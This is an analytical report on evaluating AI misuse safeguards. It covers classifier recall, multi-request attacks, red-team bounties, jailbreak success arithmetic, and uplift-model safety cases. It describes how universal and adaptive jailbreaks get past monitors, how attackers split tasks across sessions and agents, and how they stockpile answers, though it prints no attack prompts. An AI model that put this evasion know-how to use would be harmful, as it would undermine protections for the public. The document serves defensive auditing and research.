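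The best pairs of sources have little in common with each other, such as a classifier and reports from victims or police. Both sources must cover the same period and kind of harm, and reviewers must confirm the cases from each. Even then, an auditor should treat the estimate of missed requests as a minimum unless the developer can show that the two sources don't tend to miss the same cases.

### When no single request is harmful

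All of these methods count individual requests, so they do not measure harm that arises only from a combination of benign requests. Suppose someone obtains a dangerous plan by asking eight questions that a student might innocently ask. A reviewer reading them one at a time would mark all eight benign, so the classifier would have no recorded misses and its recall would be unchanged. Even finding no misses in 3 million reviewed requests would not rule out such a case.

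Anthropic has warned about a similar gap in tests of its models. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company said that people work up to a harmful answer step by step, so a model can handle the first message properly and still respond badly a few messages later. Attackers can also spread a harmful task across sessions. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

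A monitor's ability to detect harmful requests depends on how much information it receives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses three main set-ups. In the baseline, the monitor rates the assistant's action in a single message from 1 to 10. In the second, it receives a list of the sub-tasks and judges the intention behind them. In the third, it receives the whole conversation so far, including the assistant's replies, and judges the assistant's latest action. A pre-request classifier that reads only the newest message is closest to the baseline.

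Measuring recall per attack instead of per request can also make a safeguard look better. Suppose an attacker needs ten requests, and the classifier has an independent 20% chance of flagging each one. Recall is 20% per request, but the classifier has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of flagging at least one of the ten. The higher figure matters only if someone connects the flag to the attacker's other activity and acts before the attacker has what they need. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night, which allows it to do this for repeat offenders.

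To estimate misses of this kind, reviewers have to sample whole accounts over a period. If they read three months of activity from 3,000 random accounts and find no harmful campaigns, the rule of three implies that up to 0.1% of accounts could still contain one, or 1,000 accounts on a service with a million. Each account takes far longer to read than a request, and an attacker who uses several accounts may still go unnoticed.

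### What reviewers are allowed to read

Privacy rules often prevent developers from taking the samples these methods need. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring service that looks for misuse across many requests from a business customer. Abdullahi reports that the customer stores the conversations and controls the encryption keys. When the system flags possible misuse, the customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives details such as the category of harm and the status of the case, but cannot read the prompts or responses.

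Some customers have their own staff review flagged transcripts, and Anthropic can't sample the rest. This protects confidential work but creates verification bias, because only flagged transcripts get reviewed. Suppose such customers send 3 million of a service's 10 million daily requests. A random review of the other 7 million can't be used to draw conclusions about these 3 million, and large businesses probably send a different mix of requests from everyone else. The developer could ask customers to review random samples and report only the counts. Otherwise, it should state what share of traffic its estimate leaves out.

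Retention rules limit what anyone can check later. Anthropic could run Sonnet 5 over the contractor chats because it still had the transcripts. Business Today reports that Anthropic may retain conversations flagged by self-assessment for investigation. If a developer keeps flagged conversations and deletes the others sooner, a better classifier built next year can be run only on the conversations the old one flagged. The developer can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of passed requests before deleting them, and keeping the counts and sampling weights.

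Automated reading may reduce the intrusion. Since February 2026, Anthropic has run a pilot in which outside researchers write a fixed set of questions, Claude answers them for a sample of conversations, and the system tallies or groups the answers. An auditor could use a similar tool to estimate how many of the conversations the classifier passed contained a harmful request. But Claude would be the second classifier, and it would miss an unknown share of harmful requests. If it also wrongly flagged 1 benign conversation in 1,000, a sample of a million would produce about 1,000 false positives, and someone would need permission to read the flagged conversations to check whether any were harmful.

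## Testing against adversaries who adapt

### What retries do to a low success rate

With Anthropic's first classifiers in place, 4.4% of the attacks in its synthetic test still succeeded. That is the chance for a single attempt, and a real attacker who gets blocked can try again. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who changes the request in response to what the safeguards block, but even an attacker who learns nothing benefits from retries. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

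1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 36% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

At a success rate of 4.4% per attempt, the attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the 16th attempt. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is a serious obstacle if each one takes a day but a minor one if a program makes them.

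### Why attempts are not independent

Attempts on the same request often fail for the same reason. If the classifier recognises a topic reliably, the hundredth rewording may do no better than the first. In the extreme case, 44 of every 1,000 requests always succeed and the other 956 always fail. The success rate is then 4.4% whether the attacker makes one attempt or a hundred.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. Each request has its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average chance is α / (α + β), and the chance that all N attempts at a request fail is

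Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The correlation between two attempts at the same request is 1 / (α + β + 1). Keeping the average at 4.4% and varying the correlation gives:

| Correlation | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.4% | 36% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 31% | 79% |
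| 0.5 | 4.4% | 12% | 21% |

The same 4.4% could therefore lead to very different results after 100 attempts. An auditor can't tell which applies by trying each attack once, but could by trying each request many times. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of between one and two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that, against one OpenAI model, the attack method that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

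Repeating a plainly worded harmful request rarely produced a harmful answer in a test by FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 360 such requests to four models, ten times each. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

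Attackers can improve their chance of success by learning from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance and gains one percentage point from each failure by noticing what the system blocks. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with 10% without learning. Attackers can also share what they learn. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the attempts it took to find.

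The 36% and 99% therefore illustrate how quickly a small rate can add up. They aren't forecasts, and the true figures could be lower or higher.

### The same safeguards against two sets of attacks

In the main part of FAR.AI's test, the results depended heavily on who chose the attacks. Timm and colleagues started with 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the same techniques. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 test requests in any of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

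| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These figures count attacks that work on most requests, and they measure the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they are not miss rates for a classifier. But recall has the same weakness. SpaceXAI could truthfully report that about 94% of 1,000 attacks on Grok 4.5 failed to become universal jailbreaks, while a critic could just as accurately report that 77% of 500 attacks succeeded.

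The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, so someone concentrating on Grok 4.5 might have done even better. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks worked best in almost the same domains as expert-guided attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). An auditor with a small budget could therefore use random attacks to find the weakest domain, but not to estimate how weak it is.

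Results also differed between domains, which the totals don't show. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology in either set. Its provider's systems also rejected plain requests before generation most often in biology, at 81% and 83% on the two halves of the test set. They rejected none of the plain requests about explosives at that stage. This pattern is consistent with an early filter preventing universal jailbreaks. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks across 1,500 attacks even though its provider's systems rejected under 3% of plain chemical requests before generation, so other layers must have stopped those attacks. For Fable 5, the early rejection rate was 100% in every domain.

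### What zero out of 1,500 rules out

The search found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the attacks the program could have generated are universal. With more than 100 million possible combinations, 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The random search suggests that someone is unlikely to find one quickly by chance.

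The same arithmetic gives 0.6% for the 500 expert-guided attacks, but this figure is harder to interpret because one person wrote all of them. They are at best a sample of what that person would try.

The definition of success covers only universal attacks, so it excludes an attack that works on half the requests in a domain. Such an attack may still be enough for someone with one question.

The grader also missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall below the 75% cut-off. The errors are probably not random, because a grader is more likely to miss a borderline answer than a complete one, and this grader counted hundreds of attacks on Grok 4.5 as successful. But nobody has measured its miss rate on models as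 resistant as Fable 5. Timm and colleagues checked 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by hand, but found no real successes from which to calculate a miss rate.

The largest gap is that Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack according to how the target responds, mainly because of the cost. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that on Fable 5, fixed attacks succeeded in 0.04% of attempts and the most successful adaptive ones in 5.02%. That study covered a much wider range of harms, many of them far less serious than weapons, and an attack had to work on only one request. It therefore doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result of zero, but it suggests that results from fixed attacks are weak evidence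 about adaptive ones.

An auditor can take the zero result as good evidence that the system resists an attacker who combines well-known techniques and moves on when they fail. It is weak evidence that the system resists a different expert with different ideas, and no evidence that it resists someone who studies its responses and adapts.

### What human red-teamers found

Human red-teamers adapt. Sharma and colleagues describe Anthropic's first large test, in which 183 active participants could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The figure in the announcement, "more than 3,000 hours", is close to the bottom of that range. The estimate may be too high because it relies on participants' own reports of their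 hours.

None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

This test could be described as finding "no universal jailbreak" or "nine serious failures," depending on how a serious failure is defined. Cunningham and colleagues later used a threshold of more than five of eight questions for a high-risk vulnerability. The nine reports would probably meet that threshold or come close.

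In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people who got past at least the first of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no universal jailbreaks.

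This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier test, which found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. By the rule of three, that finding is consistent with a true rate of up to one per 1,600 hours. The rate here, one in 3,700 hours, is well within that limit, although the two tests used different classifiers and questions.

Cunningham and colleagues then had red-teamers attack four systems. The counts for the older design and the exchange classifier were too small to show which was better, and adding the other two systems doesn't settle the matter. For x failures, the exact 95% Poisson interval, which suits rare events, runs from

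½ χ²(0.025; 2x) to ½ χ²(0.975; 2x + 2),

where χ²(q; k) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability q. Dividing both limits by the number of queries gives an interval for the rate:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
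| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | about 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. If the final system and the 2025 design were equally vulnerable, the final system would still have had at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. The paper accurately states that the final system had the lowest discovery rate, but the evidence that it is the most robust is weak.

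There is somewhat better evidence that the newer designs as a group improved on the old one. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If the newer designs were no better, the old design would have had at least 13 of the 21 failures only about 4% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because one skilled participant may have found several related vulnerabilities.

The red-teaming conditions changed too. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes probably made the test harder for the newer systems, which would strengthen the case for them. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Free queries encourage people to send more, which lowers the number of failures per query even if the system is no harder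 to break.

The most important result, reported in a footnote, is that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets the system to answer all the questions in about as much detail as a model without safeguards. No bounty participant found one in 569,000 queries. The paper doesn't report how many hours the experts spent, or whether they also attacked the final system. Even so, the result shows that a bounty with hundreds of participants can miss what a few specialists find, and adding more participants of the same kind might not fix this.

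### Hours, money and queries as measures of effort

Determined attackers usually find some way past a classifier, so a developer may report how much effort it took instead of whether anyone succeeded. The usual measures of effort can give very different impressions of the same test.

Hours are the easiest measure of effort to understand, but an auditor should ask whose hours were counted. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours, but that figure leaves out everyone who failed. All the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, which includes time spent by beginners who may have had no chance of succeeding.

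Cunningham and colleagues also point out that those 30 hours are the longest minimum discovery time among their four systems. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries. If 13 people break one system and only one person breaks another, the fastest of the 13 will probably be quicker than that one person, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average discovery time was 30 hours for the final system and 33 for the two-stage system. The single universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

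Human and automated attacks can be compared by how much they cost. Timm and colleagues spent an average of about $58 on random attacks for each universal jailbreak they found for Grok 4.5, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover the price of using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The cost also depends heavily on how the attacker searches. In a second calculation, which corrects for near-duplicate attacks, finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 would cost $102 if the attacker first tries each attack on eight requests, and $719 if the attacker tests every attack in full from the start.

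The report puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at more than $14,200 for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The search found none, so the figure is a statistical lower limit, based on the rule of three, for someone searching at random through the same attacks. An expert with a better idea could spend far less, and if those attacks include no universal jailbreak, no amount of spending on that search would find one. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, even though the formula uses each model's own price, so auditors shouldn't use it to rank them.

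Queries are easy to count from logs, and dividing discoveries by queries adjusts for differences in test size, which is why Cunningham and colleagues chose this rate as their main measure. But a query can be a carefully written request or one of thousands that a script produced. The final system's red-teamers sent about 114 queries an hour, which suggests that many of them used some automation.

The query total also depends on which users are included. Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to exclude people using the free access for something else. A more permissive classifier blocks fewer queries, so some users could fall below 5% and their queries would be left out of the total. An auditor should ask for the number of discoveries, the total hours and the total queries, because any one of them alone can mislead.

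### What a credible adaptive test specifies

A statement such as "red-teamers found no universal jailbreak" means little without a description of who they were and what they could do. A developer should settle at least six things before the test starts. Here is an invented example:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill | 5 specialists who have broken similar safeguards before, and 50 experienced bounty participants |
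| Time | 200 hours for each specialist and 40 for each participant |
| Feedback | Immediate notice of every block, and a score for every answer |
| Access | The version that customers use, with unlimited queries, no bans and a description of the safeguards |
| Incentives | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, with extra pay for more detailed answers |
| Stopping rule | After 3,000 hours in total, whatever anyone has found |

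If these testers found nothing, the auditor could conclude that similar testers would find at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Results for the specialists should also appear separately. They account for only 1,000 of the 3,000 hours, so the upper limit for them alone would be one per 333 hours.

Feedback determines how quickly a tester can adapt. In the first bounty programme, participants could usually resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. The public demonstration scored answers automatically. A real attacker would get no score and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. But an attacker usually learns at once whether the system has blocked a request, so a test that withholds this information makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

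Testers should have access to the complete deployed system. During the first programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to an error that let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifier. An attacker could still exploit such an error, so an auditor estimating residual harm should count it unless the developer has shown that the deployed version doesn't have it.

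Incentives affect how far testers go. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants earned their reward once they got answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and might have found more powerful attacks if they'd had a reason to continue. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the unprotected model's detail. Even a $35,000 reward may be too little to attract someone who could earn more elsewhere, or to simulate the effort of a state with a large budget.

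The stopping rule prevents a developer from ending the test while the result is still good. It also affects how precisely the test can estimate the average time to a success. If a test ends at the first success, after 30 hours, and successes occur at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 8 to 1,200 hours. Continuing for a fixed time after the first success would show whether it was luck.

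### Whether bans and patches make retries costly

Developers can reply that these tests are too pessimistic. Anthropic made this argument about its week-long public demonstration, during which it left the classifiers unchanged. On a real service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the classifiers when someone found a weakness.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, and simple arithmetic shows when it works best. Suppose a developer bans each account after five blocked attempts, and attempts are independent:

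| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success before a ban | Average number of accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 20% | 5 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 200 |

If a new account costs $20 and takes an hour of work, an attacker needs about $100 and 5 hours at a success rate of 4.4%, but $4,000 and 200 hours at 0.1%. Bans add considerable protection to a strong classifier but little to a weak one unless new accounts are hard to get.

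Bans also depend on the classifier flagging requests, so an attacker whose requests pass unflagged accumulates no blocks. Someone who develops a method on another company's model may need only a few attempts on this one. Timm and colleagues similarly note that attackers can switch to whichever model will help them. Their test sent at least 60,000 requests to each model, nearly all of them seeking dangerous information, and their report doesn't mention any account being banned. They may have had the developers' permission, so this doesn't show that bans never happen, but it gives auditors a good reason to ask how quickly they do.

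Fast patching helps most against shared methods. If 50 people a day use a published jailbreak, fixing it after 3 days instead of 30 cuts its uses from 1,500 to 150. But the developer has to discover the method first, and the classifier doesn't flag successful attacks. A patch may also leave related weaknesses open. After the first bounty programme, Anthropic did further testing, found two new classes of attack on the 2025 design, and replaced that design instead of patching it.

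A developer that relies on bans and patches can test them the same way it tests the classifier. One group of red-teamers would work with no bans, to show what the safeguards can withstand. Another would face normal enforcement and pay for new accounts out of a fixed budget. The difference in their results would show how much enforcement contributes. Without such a test, an auditor has no basis for reducing the estimated risk by any particular amount to account for enforcement.

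## Turning attack effort into a safety case

Suppose red-teamers need an average of eight hours to get each useful answer past a system's safeguards. That would deter someone who can spare a weekend but perhaps not someone who can spare a year, so an auditor also needs to know how much time attackers are willing to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, shows how a developer could combine the effort required with the effort attackers will make in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the numbers are only illustrative.

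### The limit on risk

Clymer and colleagues give no value for T, the threshold that expected harm must stay below. T could be measured in deaths or dollars per year. They expect the developer to set it by converting the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers.

The argument starts from the premise that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument a control safety case. The alternative, an inability safety case, is an argument that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker.

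Clymer and colleagues count misuse as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume that nobody succeeds faster. The method therefore suits long projects, such as making a weapon. They leave open how to handle harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

### Measuring the effort

The developer measures effort in three steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of one route to harm, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards.
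2. Red-teamers try to get the answers, using any wording and starting with whichever requests they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
3. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent, then combines the curves and extends the trend.

An auditor should ask how much of the final curve is measured. If the best red-teamer fulfilled 20 of 50 requests, the effort needed for the other 30 is extrapolated.

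The developer tests bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their totals for each ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that measurement for illegal methods that the team can't use.

Grading errors can distort the curve. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that counting a grader's refusal to judge an answer as a failed attack would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard tested. The same mistake in an effort curve would overstate how hard the safeguards are to evade.

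A more basic objection is that red-teamers may not resemble real attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that red-teaming results depend on the choice of participants, time and tasks, and that people often rely on such studies without knowing where their assumptions fail. Clymer and colleagues argue that the red team doesn't have to match real attackers if it is stronger than they are. The developer they describe hires red-teamers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, gives them at least the resources a novice would have, and doesn't let them own shares in the company.

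This reply is convincing for novices working alone, but the safety case excludes everyone else, based on expert judgement that the assistant adds risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. A fraud study by the UK AI Security Institute instead used three attacker profiles: non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals and organised groups. An auditor could ask for a separate calculation for each profile.

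### The uplift model

The uplift model converts effort into expected harm. The risk in any scenario is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The harm that the assistant adds is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

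Safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a week, r requests take r/Q weeks without safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker also spends E(r) weeks evading them, so

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some attackers run out of time or patience first.

Only one of the model's seven inputs, E(r), comes from testing the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time budgets and the chance of success without AI. They use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate Q and the chance of success with the unprotected assistant.

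Human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, could replace some of this guesswork. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that such measurements should become standard practice. The trials would help estimate the two success curves, but not the number of attackers or their patience.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 100 novices attempt the same harmful project, with these time budgets:

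| Time budget | Attempts a year |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 |
| 8 weeks | 25 |
| 12 weeks | 15 |
| 20 weeks | 10 |
| 30 weeks | 6 |
| 52 weeks | 4 |

The project takes 40 weeks without an AI assistant and 6 weeks with an unprotected one, which has to supply 50 answers. Anyone who doesn't have enough time gives up. Those who finish have a 5% chance of success.

If each answer takes eight hours of evasion, the safeguards add 400 hours, or 10 forty-hour weeks, and the project takes 16 weeks. Only the 20 people with budgets of 20 weeks or more can finish, so the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.05, or 1 a year. The same calculation for other levels of effort gives:

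| Scenario | Weeks needed | Share who give up | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 96% | 0.2 | none |
| Unprotected assistant | 6 | 40% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Safeguards add 1 week | 7 | 40% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Safeguards add 4 weeks | 10 | 65% | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| Safeguards add 10 weeks | 16 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Safeguards add 20 weeks | 26 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

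If the tolerated level is one added success a year, the system passes with 10 weeks of added effort and fails with 4.

In this example, the first week of added effort deters nobody, because everyone who could finish in six weeks can also finish in seven. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it rose from minutes to several hours. If novices also needed only several hours, the increase would deter nobody in the example. Novices may need far longer, but a 40-fold increase in expert time doesn't by itself show that anyone would give up.

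The formula also fails at the other extreme. If safeguards added 50 weeks, nobody using the assistant could finish, and the formula would give −0.2 added successes, as if releasing the assistant had prevented harm. An auditor should treat a negative result as zero, because attackers can work without the assistant.

### Which estimate drives the result

The next table shows the added successes a year for different numbers of attempts, with the mix of time budgets unchanged:

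| Attempts a year | 4 weeks of added effort | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1.55 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 8 | 3 |

Raising the effort from 4 weeks to 20 divides the result by about five, while raising the number of attempts from 10 to 1,000 multiplies it by 100. If experts disagree this much about the number of attempts, their disagreement changes the result more than anything the red team could measure.

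An error in the effort estimate can change the result more than an equally large error in the number of attempts. Halving the number of attempts always halves the result, but doubling the effort from 10 weeks to 20 cuts it by more than 60%. Effort matters most when it is close to the time many attackers have to spare.

The number of attempts is a guess, since many failed attempts are probably never discovered. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution could burden companies with false alarms. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

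Instead of choosing a single estimate for the number of attempts a year, an auditor can find the number at which the conclusion changes. With 10 weeks of added effort, each attempt adds 0.008 successes on average, so expected successes stay within the limit of one a year for up to 125 attempts. With 4 weeks, they stay within it for only up to 64. Experts may find it easier to judge whether there are more than 125 attempts a year than to estimate the exact number.

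Clymer and colleagues also assume that releasing the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* instead lets AI affect both the number of attackers and how often they attack. Suppose the assistant encourages another 100 people to try. With 10 weeks of added effort, expected successes rise to 2 a year with the assistant and stay at 0.2 without it. The assistant adds 1.8 successes a year instead of 0.8, so the system fails.

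### Where recall and benign refusals enter

Recall has no place of its own in the uplift model, but it affects how long evasion takes. Suppose each try takes an hour, tries are independent and every try that the classifier misses produces a useful answer. At a recall of 87.5%, an attacker needs an average of eight tries for each answer. Other values of recall give:

| Recall on the attackers' tries | Hours per answer | Weeks added for 50 answers | Successes added a year |
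|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 1.55 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 25 | 0 |

These figures hold only if recall is measured on what attackers actually try, rather than on a fixed test set. An attacker who spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak can then get all 50 answers with little further work. The classifier then adds only about one week to the attacker's work, which leaves 2.8 added successes a year, even if it still catches 95% of the test set.

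Recall also affects how much time attackers lose to bans. If the attacker in the eight-hour case loses ten accounts and takes 20 hours to replace each one, the replacements add another five weeks, and the added successes fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

Once the red team has measured the effort needed to evade the whole system, the safety case no longer needs the classifier's recall as a separate input. Multiplying the result by the classifier's miss rate would count the same protection twice. Recall is still useful for deciding which layer to improve.

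The model doesn't include the benign refusal rate, which matters only for the separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place. As evidence for that claim, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove the safeguards. They don't consider commercial pressure to loosen the threshold, and a low benign refusal rate would be relevant evidence about that pressure.

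### When someone publishes a universal jailbreak

In the worked example, a published universal jailbreak would eventually raise added successes from 0.8 to 2.8 a year. Clymer and colleagues expect the danger to grow after release, as many more people look for weaknesses.

The developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. After release, it keeps the red team working, with access to social media and black markets. If the forecast risk rises above T, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

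Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that the developer never fixes. Risk crossed T three months after the jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary.

The month allowed for a correction starts when the developer identifies the problem. If risk crosses T after three months, the developer therefore has two months to discover the jailbreak. A group that keeps its method private could go undetected for longer. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

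Attackers could also stockpile answers. Someone who collects all 50 answers on the day a jailbreak appears can keep using them after the developer fixes it. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice gains nothing from asking more questions per day than the project currently needs. This is reasonable if later questions depend on the results of earlier work, but not if the attacker can list all the questions at the start.

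The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems. An auditor should therefore ask for the estimated risk with and without a public jailbreak, and for evidence of how quickly the developer found and fixed previous jailbreaks.

### The AISI principles and template

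Clymer and colleagues follow the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. An accompanying template turns the principles into questions for a developer to answer. The steps ask for the following:

| Step | What the developer states | In the example safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the safeguards must prevent, by which actors and under what assumptions | Misuse by novices stays below T |
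| Safeguards plan | Safeguards that control access, block harmful behaviour and keep the protection working | Identity checks, refusal training, classifiers, bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and patches |
| Evidence | Results of red-teaming, fixed test sets or automated attacks, with third parties gathering or assessing the evidence | Effort curves and the uplift model |
| Regular assessment | How the developer will keep retesting the safeguards | Continuous red-teaming and a one-month limit for corrections |
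| Decision | Why the evidence and the plan for retesting are sufficient | The written safety case |

Recall on an adversarial test set is one of several types of evidence for the third step, so a developer that reports only recall leaves most of the template unanswered.

The principles let developers derive the requirements from their own policies, so a developer could complete every step and still set a requirement that is too easy to meet. AISI describes the safety case as one possible way to connect evaluations to decisions, and expects some developers to need stricter thresholds or different threat models.

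### Criticism and use

Researchers in engineering safety think this approach starts too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that a safety case in aviation or nuclear power covers a system from early development until it goes out of use. Engineers use both how they designed an aircraft and the tests it passed to argue that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues list the Clymer example among safety cases that omit development or cover it only briefly.

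The criticism is fair. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues discuss removing dangerous knowledge from the model, but in their main argument they assume the model is dangerous. They cover the period after release in much more detail.

Feakins and colleagues also describe a UK principle that could make the argument stricter. Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the worked example, a developer with 0.8 added successes a year meets the limit of one, but under the UK principle it would still have to add a cheap measure that cut the figure to 0.3.

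Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, where Clymer also works, doubts that safety cases should be the main document companies publish. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that developers would write bad ones and that their employees would look less hard for evidence of risk. He prefers a risk report, which compiles the evidence on how dangerous the company's systems are, though he suggests it could include a safety case for others to criticise. The example partly supports his concern, because many of its claims rest on "expert assessment", and experts chosen by the developer may be too optimistic.

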